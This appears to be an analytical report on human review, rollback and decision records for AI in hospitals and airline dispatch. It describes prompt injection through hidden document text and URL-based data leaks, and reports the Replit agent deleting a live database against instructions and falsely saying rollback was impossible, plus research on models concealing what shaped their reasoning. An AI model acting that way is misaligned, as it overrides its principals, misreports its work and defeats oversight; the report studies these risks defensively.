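*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both *k* and *b*. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from a retrieval system called CORA, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

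Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened to CORA's right and wrong answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those, so *k* was about 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *b* was about 10%. In most of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and not accepted CORA's correction. As a review of CORA's output, the process raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%.

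Although the physicians were not trying to edit CORA's answers, they faced the same choice as any reviewer who disagrees with a model, and they had no reliable way to tell which answer was right. A reviewer who has to justify every change might spoil far fewer correct answers.

Review can work much better. *For the record*, a review of note-drafting tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

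| What people reviewed | Share of wrong outputs they overcame |
|---|---|
| Drafted replies to patients (PcMED Project) | About 33% |
| Answers to dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | About 34% |
| Suggested mammogram ratings (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Notes from speech recognition (*For the record*) | About 88%, measured as the fall in significant errors |

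The notes were probably easier to correct because errors were so common that nobody could expect a clean draft, misheard words often make no sense in their sentence, and a clinician who made the recording knows what it should contain. Notes written by a current language model have fewer errors, and the remaining errors read smoothly. *For the record* cites one simulation in which editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average.

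### When the model alone does better

If the physicians in the CORA experiment had copied CORA's answers, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%. Other experiments have found the same pattern, including one that tested Google's AMIE on difficult diagnoses. These results raise the question of why a person should stay in the process if they make the result worse.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three relevant randomised trials of physicians using AI. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. ICT&health reports figures from the University of Virginia's health system for a similar comparison: about 90% for ChatGPT alone, 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for physicians who couldn't. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment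 and care decisions than those without, as measured by their scores, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination was "statistically significantly worse" than the better of the two working alone, Malone told MIT Sloan. Combinations were more promising when people alone outperformed AI alone and in tasks that involved creating content.

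That is a demanding comparison, because it may be unclear in advance whether the person or the AI is better at a given task. A hospital considering giving its staff a model will first want to know whether they do better with it than without it. They usually do, according to *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, a blog post on the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the experiments are fairly old.

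One of three replies from defenders of human review is that the test cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them down, which is a large part of a doctor's work. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) takes the results seriously but accepts that such tests don't reflect the full range of practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. In the Nigerian clinics, too, the advice seemed less useful to physicians who had met the patients.

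This reply is convincing when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. A dispatcher who has just spoken to Eastlake about its fuel trucks can correct a ranking that the model could not have corrected from the notices alone. The argument is weak if the reviewer sees the same text as the model and has less time to read it.

Another reply is that patients and passengers want someone to answer for a decision, but holding a person responsible doesn't make that person better at finding errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that human review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it requires extra documentation and exposes the doctor to blame if the tool is right.

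The third reply is that average scores are a poor measure of rare failures. If a model fails badly in one case in 1,000, a test with 200 cases has an 82% chance of containing no such failure. It is plausible that a person who does worse on average may still notice that a recommended dose is a hundred times too high, but this needs separate evidence. The physicians who checked the drafted replies missed a child's diabetic emergency 15 times out of 20, so human review can miss even the most serious errors.

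Together, the trials give good reason not to assume that review helps. An operator can use its own cases to test the model alone, people alone and both together, counting severe errors separately. If reviewers introduce more errors than they catch, it may be better to restrict what they can change, or to send them only cases where they have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Laws that require real review

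Some critics think that much human review exists only on paper. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, summarises a viewpoint article by Abulibdeh and colleagues in The Lancet of 6 June 2026. They argue that human oversight of AI in health care works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection, for three reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale.
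- A single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harm to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.
- Clinicians work under constraints that leave no room to question the output properly.

The article argues for treating AI as one voice in clinical deliberation, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. It reports no new experiment. Its point about working conditions has good support from research on workload, but in the drafted-replies test, reviewers missed serious errors even though the simulation had only 18 messages.

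The law professor W. Nicholson Price II similarly thinks that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). A commentary from Duke and Erasmus MC, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, keeps human review but requires that the reviewer have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

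Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the same ground. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
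- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* observes, in a discussion of nursing, that oversight requires someone with the time and standing to exercise it, which makes staffing a safety measure. A hospital could have a well-designed override button but no staff with time to decide when to use it.

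Arizona regulates the reviewer's conduct instead of the system's design. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The law took effect after 30 June 2026. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, but the enacted text does not mention AI. An earlier version of the bill barred AI by name from denying claims.

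An insurer can't escape the broader wording by calling its software something other than AI. The wording also applies only to denials, where a careless review does the patient most harm. But the word "solely" weakens it, because a director who reads a model's recommendation and glances at the file has arguably not relied on the recommendation alone. The law also sets no minimum time for a review. If a director had to review 400 denials in an eight-hour day, each would get 72 seconds, and an inspector who checked only signatures would not notice.

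### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Putting the source beside the claim** helps reviewers, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the CORA experiment, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one in 76.9% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the correct answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

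The experiment didn't assign citation support at random. Physicians who already found an answer plausible may have judged its citations more favourably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. A sensible rule for reviewers would be to reject any answer whose citations don't support it, but not to treat a supporting citation as proof that the answer is correct.

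Explanations have a poorer record. They made little difference in the Ohio State study, and *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. A passage from the manual at least gives the dispatcher evidence independent of the model that made the error, unlike the model's own explanation.

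**Judging before seeing the output** has some support. The CORA physicians improved, but they all judged first, so the experiment can't show that the order helped. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both did better than conventional resources.

**Warnings about doubtful outputs** have direct experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 72 physicians who had AI training. Each was given six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians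 with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which one worked. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning light look better than it would in practice. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, 89% of red lights mark wrong outputs. If only 2% are wrong, that falls to 14%, and reviewers may soon learn to ignore the light.

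A system can also withhold an output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but increased false negatives, where people wrongly judge a case to be clear. Some reviewers may take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, so showing "not assessed" would be safer than leaving the space empty.

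**Planted test errors** are a good way to measure *k*, but the trials that used them were experiments and don't show that planting errors in live work makes reviewers more careful. An airline could occasionally insert a false record among the parsed notices and see whether the dispatcher corrects it. If the dispatcher caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the true share would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including omissions. Before the commit, a program would have to remove any that the dispatcher missed, because they could otherwise mark an open runway as closed in the live system.

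**Workload limits** have only indirect support. Time pressure and high workload make automation bias more likely, so giving each reviewer fewer outputs should help, but none of the planted-error trials varied the number of outputs per reviewer. One way to limit workload is to use deterministic checks to choose which notices get a full review. If the checks send the dispatcher 200 of 2,000 notices, a two-hour review allows 36 seconds for each. A small random sample of the other 1,800 should also go into the queue, because the dispatcher would otherwise see none of them.

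**Second reviewers** help less than they would if reviewers missed errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss 16%. If each instead catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss 25%. They will probably miss more if the second can see that the first has already approved the output.

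A second reviewer can also spoil correct outputs. If two independent reviewers checked all 10,000 notices in the example and either could change them, they would miss 32 errors instead of 80, but spoil about 98 correct notices instead of 49. The total number of wrong notices would be 130, one more than with a single reviewer. A second reviewer is therefore best reserved for outputs where a missed error could kill someone and a wrong rejection causes only a delay, such as a chemotherapy dose that the pharmacy would have to recalculate.

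## How can a wrong output be undone?

Reviewers miss some wrong outputs, so operators also need a way to deal with errors that surface later. Discarding a draft takes almost no effort. Operators can usually roll back a database change if someone saved the old value. They can't undo an effect in the world, such as a diverted flight, and can't always compensate for it.

### A wrong runway closure

In the invented example, one notice lists the radio landing system for Brennan's runway 18 as out of service. Suppose the model records the runway itself as closed, and the dispatcher approves the record and plans a landing on Brennan's shorter runway. During the flight, the wind shifts and makes the shorter runway unusable. The crew diverts to Calloway, although runway 18 is open and a controller at Brennan could have told them so by radio if anyone had asked.

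| When someone notices the error | What the airline has to do | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| The record is still a proposal | Reject it | A few seconds |
| The record is in the database, but nobody has filed a flight plan | Restore the old value and rerun the plans that used it | Planning time |
| The airline has filed the plan, and the aircraft is at the gate | Also send air traffic control a new plan and have the pilot and dispatcher sign an amended release | Perhaps the departure slot |
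| The aircraft is in the air | Also tell the crew while they still have the fuel to reach Brennan | Fuel burned on the wrong plan |
| The aircraft has landed at Calloway | Refuel and fly on, or find the passengers other transport | The diversion |

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents, models that act through software tools, into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the customer can cancel for a fee. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

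One paper proves that compensation always has a cost, which no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical point is sound. A better model may send fewer wrong emails, but it still can't unsend them. People can lower the cost only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end.

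Zhai and colleagues also give a rule for how far back to go when a user changes the instructions midway. The system returns to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The dispatcher could do something similar by rerunning only the plans that used the wrong closure.

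### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- The system recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever makes the correction already has the authority to write that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The Brennan closure stops meeting the third condition when the airline sends a flight plan based on it to air traffic control.

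Restoring a saved copy can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi compared ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, and in some tests someone else changed the file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later changes. A merge kept the later changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row added since. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so simply comparing the two states would have suggested that the rollback had succeeded.

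If the airline restored its whole notice database to its state at 09:00, it would remove the false closure at Brennan along with every true closure that came in after nine. It is safer to restore only the Brennan record, provided nobody has changed it since the false closure was entered.

Corrections often have to cover several systems, such as a database, a planning program and a message service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that researchers have studied coordinated rollback within databases and cloud applications, but not across a mix of systems like these changed by a single agent. It proposes giving each task an identifier that every system stores with its changes. To undo the task, a program would restore the old version in systems that keep versions and make a compensating change in those that don't.

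People may also disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions. Of the 148 ratings reviewed, Sufi agreed with 75, judged the tool's actions harder to undo in 67 cases and easier in six. This imbalance is a reason to treat an action as irreversible until someone has tested how to undo it, although the review was not independent and so doesn't measure accuracy.

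### When someone has acted on a false summary

Suppose a model's summary for the morning shift leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor reads it and orders penicillin. An hour later, a nurse notices the omission and corrects the summary, but the order is still in the system and the doctor still believes the patient has no allergy.

Once people have read a wrong summary, the hospital has to do more than correct the text. It has to find out who read it, which depends on its logs, then tell them and recheck what they decided. If five people read it and each independently has a 90% chance of seeing a correction notice, the chance that all five see it is about 59%. For a serious error, someone should therefore speak to each reader instead of relying on a notice.

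A summary or a cited answer is in effect committed when someone reads it, even without a confirmation step. A withdrawal period after publication does little good if people read the text at once, so someone has to check it before it reaches the people who will use it.

### From proposal to commit

A common design for parsed records and other changes to data has seven steps:

1. The model can read notices and records, but has no password or tool for changing them.
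2. A program puts the model's output in a holding area, beside the current value.
3. Deterministic checks test the proposal. A rule that a closure requires the code CLSD in the notice would have stopped the Brennan error.
4. A person approves or rejects the proposal.
5. Ordinary software saves the old value, confirms that nobody has changed the record since the model read it, and writes the new one.
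6. For a set time, anyone with the right authority can withdraw the change before other systems use it.
7. If the model fails, staff switch to a way of working without it that they have practised.

Ordinary software makes the commit because even a correct change can go wrong while it is being made. A server may carry out a request but the confirmation gets lost, so the sender can't tell whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this fault in tests of agents running on two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of runs without the fault. When the fault was added to the cases they could otherwise complete, they succeeded in only 46.7% of them. Simply trying again carried out the action twice in 53% of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between normal work and recovery.

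The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server detect and ignore repeated requests. On the three tasks whose servers supported such keys, the agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. On five tasks with no protection against duplicates, retrying duplicated the action every time. A duplicate order for a dose may cause harm, unlike a duplicate runway closure, so the hospital's ordering system has to detect repeats whatever model it works with.

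The withdrawal period in step 6 also delays correct changes. A false closure usually wastes time and fuel, but a true closure that arrives ten minutes late could leave a closed runway in someone's plan. An airline could apply new closures immediately and hold back only reopenings. The false closure at Brennan would then take effect immediately, which is acceptable because missing a true closure is more dangerous.

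People also need to know what undoing an action won't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview that shows which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. If a dispatcher withdraws the Brennan closure after filing the plan, the preview should show that the database will change back but air traffic control will still have the old plan.

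### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as text in the same prompt. If a document contains a sentence telling the model to record a failed inspection as passed, perhaps in white print on a white page, the model may therefore follow it as if it came from the operator. This is called prompt injection, and CISA and its co-authors list it among the cybersecurity risks of AI in industrial plants. Developers can make it less likely but can't yet rule it out.

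If the model can write to the maintenance database, the hidden sentence can make it change the inspection record directly. Without write access, the model can only propose a false change, which still has to pass the checks and be approved. This limits the damage but does not make the output trustworthy, because a hidden instruction can still make the model leave a fault out of a summary.

A model with web access can also leak data by reading, because the address of a page it requests can contain that data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, 949 of them with planted instructions, to see when different rules would have required a person's approval. In 29 of those 949 runs, the attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. Requiring approval before every write would have covered that action in 18 of the 29. A stricter rule, which also required approval before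 the agent contacted an unapproved destination after reading data, would have covered all 29.

In 1,209 ordinary runs, the simpler rule led to 1,895 requests for approval, and the stricter rule added only nine. The comparison used recordings from a single older model, and it doesn't show whether a person would have refused approval. Still, an airline can take one easy precaution from it by letting the model contact only a short list of approved addresses.

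### Research on undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting a model act and having a person judge the result afterwards. This depends on being able to undo the action or, where that is impossible, on limiting the damage in advance. For example, a sent email can't be taken back after a while, so a user might let the model read email but not send it.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. One keeps the change provisional until the user confirms it, so the database can guarantee the rollback, but other users may have to wait. The other makes the change at once and has the model write a reverse operation, which a program tests on a small imitation of the database. The model also helps create that imitation, so one misunderstanding by the model could affect the change, its reversal and the test. For safety-critical records, the provisional change is the better choice.

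Patil and colleagues reported no measured results. They also accept that checking beforehand can be preferable for some work, such as an audit report.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built and tested a system that repairs faults in cloud computing services without human approval. The agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read. Only one agent at a time can make changes, and it follows a fixed procedure:

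1. It records the starting state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity of the fault again, as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines.
4. If the severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, beginning with the latest.

STRATUS refuses destructive actions that it can't undo, or replaces them with recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

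With GPT-4o, an older model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one set of tests. It solved three when it could retry but not undo the failed attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. Undo therefore made the repairs more successful as well as safer, though 13 problems is a small sample. In a second set, it solved nine of 18. In eight of those 18, it usually restarted components one by one, which worked because the simulated faults, unlike many real ones, disappeared after a restart.

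The guarantee covers only the state before and after each attempt. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a failed repair before the undo brings it back to 15. A few worse minutes may be tolerable for a website but could kill a patient on a ventilator. Chen and colleagues also warn that an action is difficult to undo when it affects something outside the system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

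### The Replit database deletion

Replit's AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that the agent had deleted his live database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

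The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and posted that "the rollback did work", as quoted by LatestLY. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the same account, while Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

To recover the data, Lemkin needed a state saved before the deletion and a working way to restore it, and he had to ignore the agent's advice. Hospital staff should get recovery instructions from a tested procedure, because the model that caused a problem may also be wrong about how to fix it. Replit's rollback discarded everything after the saved state, including the user's own edits.

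Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback, and developed a mode that lets the agent plan but not change live code. That mode resembles the separation of proposal and commit. The database was not safety-critical, but the agent's false advice about recovery would have been more dangerous in a hospital.

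### Working without the model

The December 2025 OT guidance from CISA and other agencies applies the same separation to plants. It favours designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no standing access to the plant. If data has to reach the business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer through a staging buffer, an intermediate store that the owner audits. A model that reads a hidden instruction in a maintenance report then has no connection through which to change a controller, though a person at the plant who believes its advice can still act on it.

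The agencies also want a fallback to conventional automation or manual work for every process that uses AI. Owners should set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum output quality, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Supplier contracts should specify when AI features can be switched off and leave that control with the operator.

The guidance leaves the thresholds to each owner. Suppose an airline's parser normally gets 2% of notices wrong. Each day a dispatcher checks 100 of its records at random, and the airline switches the parser off if six or more are wrong. At the normal error rate, chance would trigger the switch-off on five or six days a year. If the error rate jumped to 10%, one day's sample would have about a 94% chance of triggering it. Someone would still have to find and correct the wrong records stored before the switch-off.

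The airline also needs enough people for the fallback. Typing 2,000 notices a day into fields by hand, at 60 seconds each, takes more than 33 hours of work. Entering only the 300 or so that concern the day's flights takes about five hours, but dispatchers then need a reliable way to pick them out without the parser.

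## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision?

Whether an airline can find the wrong records a faulty parser produced, and work out why nobody caught them, depends on what the system stored when it created each record.

### The record for one notice

After the false closure of Brennan's runway 18, where only the landing system was out of service, an investigator would want at least the following entries, all of them invented:

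| Item | Entry for the Brennan notice | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | `A) KQBN B) 2610140600 C) 2610142300 E) ILS RWY 18 U/S` | What did the model receive? |
| Documents and passages retrieved | Code list, edition 3: the entries for ILS and RWY, none for U/S | Was the supporting material current and complete? |
| Instructions | Full text of prompt version 14 and schema version 6 | What was the task, and which answers did the schema permit? |
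| Model and settings | Model name and version, supplier, access route, temperature 0 | Which system produced the output? |
| Raw output | Airport KQBN, runway 18, status closed, 06:00 to 23:00 UTC | What did the model write before other software changed anything? |
| Check results | Format, dates and runway number passed; no rule for the word "closed" | Which errors could the checks have stopped? |
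| What the reviewer saw | The parsed fields, with the original notice behind a button | Could the dispatcher have noticed the error? |
| What the reviewer did | Didn't open the notice, changed nothing, approved under a personal login | Who accepted the output, and in what form? |
| Times (UTC) | Notice in 09:06:10, output 09:06:14, on screen 09:14:02, approved 09:14:06 | What was known when, and how long did the review take? |

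These entries suggest that the error occurred because the search didn't supply the meaning of U/S, the model produced a wrong one, no check compared the result with the notice, and the dispatcher approved it in four seconds. The airline could fix each of these problems separately. If it had kept only the final record, the investigator would see a closure with a dispatcher's name on it and might investigate only the dispatcher.

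Retrieval, summarisation and ranking need some different entries. For a cited answer, the system should store every passage the search returned, including those the answer didn't cite. For a summary, it should store the shift log as it stood when the summary was generated. For a ranked list, it should store the options the filter removed and the order in which the rest appeared on the screen.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends recording two further items for systems that act: any signs of uncertainty when the model produced the output, and the rule that authorised the action. It also suggests that operators in high-stakes work justify their decisions in their own words. A typed sentence is better evidence of thought than a click, but typing one for each of 2,000 notices would take more than eight hours at 15 seconds each. An airline would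 have to reserve typed justifications for cases such as overriding a warning.

Even a complete record of one output leaves out decisions that people made earlier. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that accountability needs records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its results, because explanations of the model cover only part of that process. For Brennan, those records would include who chose the parser, how it performed on notices containing U/S before the airline bought it, and who decided that one approval was enough.

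The record must also be hard to change without anyone noticing. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system that uses a hash chain. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain contains the hash of the entry before it, so someone who edits an old entry would have to recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. An outside party that keeps a copy of the latest hash could still detect the edit. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

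### Recording and replaying

An investigator always needs a recording of what happened. A replay, which sends the same request through the same system again, can show whether the same output comes back, but it cannot recover what was on the dispatcher's screen.

Replay is useful for testing explanations. The investigator could add the meaning of U/S to the prompt and run the Brennan notice again. If the model now leaves the runway open, the missing definition was probably the cause, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But if it misreads the notice in only 30% of runs, it would give five correct answers in a row 17% of the time without any change to the prompt.

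Suzuki built a system to avoid this problem. It assesses whether medical device documents meet given requirements. All 776 assessments gave identical results when he interrupted the system, changed the order of the work or moved it to another machine of the same type. Rerunning such a system after a change to a prompt or document identifies exactly which assessments the change affects. Suzuki regards stored outputs alone as weaker evidence, because they can't show that the approved system still produces them. He works for the company that sells the system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result.

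### Why the same request can give different answers

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a program picks among likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely one, but the answer can still change because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 when it rounds after each addition from left to right, but to 1,001 when it adds the two small numbers first.

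A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its processors group additions differently for batches of different sizes, which changes how the results are rounded. The scores that a model gives to possible tokens can therefore change slightly when other customers are busy. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines identified varying load as the main cause of these changes. Willison (2025) quotes their remark that servers without graphics processors (GPUs) have the same problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens, doesn't help because the seed doesn't affect rounding.

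A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but usually had almost nothing in common after the first difference. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). A parsed notice is much shorter than these answers, but one different token can still change "open" to "closed".

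Customers of commercial models see more variation than this. Suzuki sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two routes), five times on each of two days. In each request, the model had to judge whether a device's documents met one requirement. Every deployment gave different outputs for at least one request, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict, such as from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". The cited evidence varied more than the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests in one day and changed the passages it cited on 23.

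Only one of the seven models ran at temperature zero without extra reasoning. It changed its verdict on four requests through one route and on none through the other, although that difference could be chance. Most of the others rejected the temperature setting or ignored it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the interface version dated 21 October 2026, so customers who use that version can't set it to zero.

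Repeating a request a few times is a poor test of stability. In the Mount Sinai study of unsafe instructions, about a fifth of the groups of ten repeated runs gave mixed answers. Suzuki calculates that after five identical answers, the chance that another run will differ could still be as high as 45%. An airline would need about 300 identical answers to the same notice to rule out a chance of more than 1%.

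### When the supplier changes or retires the model

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail after it is retired. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An airline that used this model on the Brennan notice on 14 October would have had less than seven weeks to rerun the notice on the same model. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models available again, but an investigator can't rely on that.

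Models can also change under the same name. During the work for *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a hosted model's average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs were empty, although the code and prompts had not changed. The model had started to use up its output allowance on reasoning. In Suzuki's test, one Google model gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two of them the next day.

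An airline can avoid these changes by running an open model on its own computers and keeping a copy, but it then has to record the hardware too. When Suzuki moved his system to a different GPU model, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. A second machine with the new GPU model reproduced the new results exactly. The EU requires technical documentation for medical devices to be available for at least ten years, or 15 for implants. A GPU model may not be on sale that long, so the stored output is likely to be all that remains of old decisions.

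### The price of identical answers

Engineers can make a model's answers independent of the batch by fixing the order of the additions, but the server then can't use some of its fastest methods. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 61.5% slowdown in Thinking Machines' first version. LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, reduced the slowdown to about 34% on average and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the standard remedy for batch-dependent answers can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%.

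One request that needs a reproducible answer can slow down all the others on a server. When Gond and colleagues included one such request among 11, the server's total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their alternative generates all text at full speed, then recomputes only the answers that must be reproducible, in blocks of fixed size. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast computation methods and fix only the values through which the batch affects which method is used. They report response times per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes.

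Even the slower modes may be fast enough for a parser. Suzuki's model made its 776 assessments in about 20 minutes on one GPU, so a parser should have plenty of time to process 2,000 short notices a day. The bigger obstacle is that the server's operator has to turn these methods on, and customers of a hosted model usually can't. Reproducible output would also address one objection behind the draft Annex 22, that the same input can produce different outputs, though it wouldn't make the outputs correct.

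### A model's account of its own reasoning

If someone asks the model why it recorded runway 18 as closed, it generates a new answer in the same way as any other text, and that answer may not describe the calculation behind the earlier output.

One of Suzuki's examples shows how little such reasons can explain. The requirement was that a study of blood glucose meters use at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, the model cited a study with ten meters and answered "satisfied". In another, it cited a different study in the same document, with two tests per meter, and answered "not satisfied". The other three runs that day gave "cannot determine". Both reasons fitted the passages they cited, but neither explained why the model had used one study rather than the other. An auditor with only one of the runs would have found a sensible explanation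 and no sign that the runs disagreed.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is also incomplete evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an investigator cannot tell from the text alone whether a particular explanation is complete.

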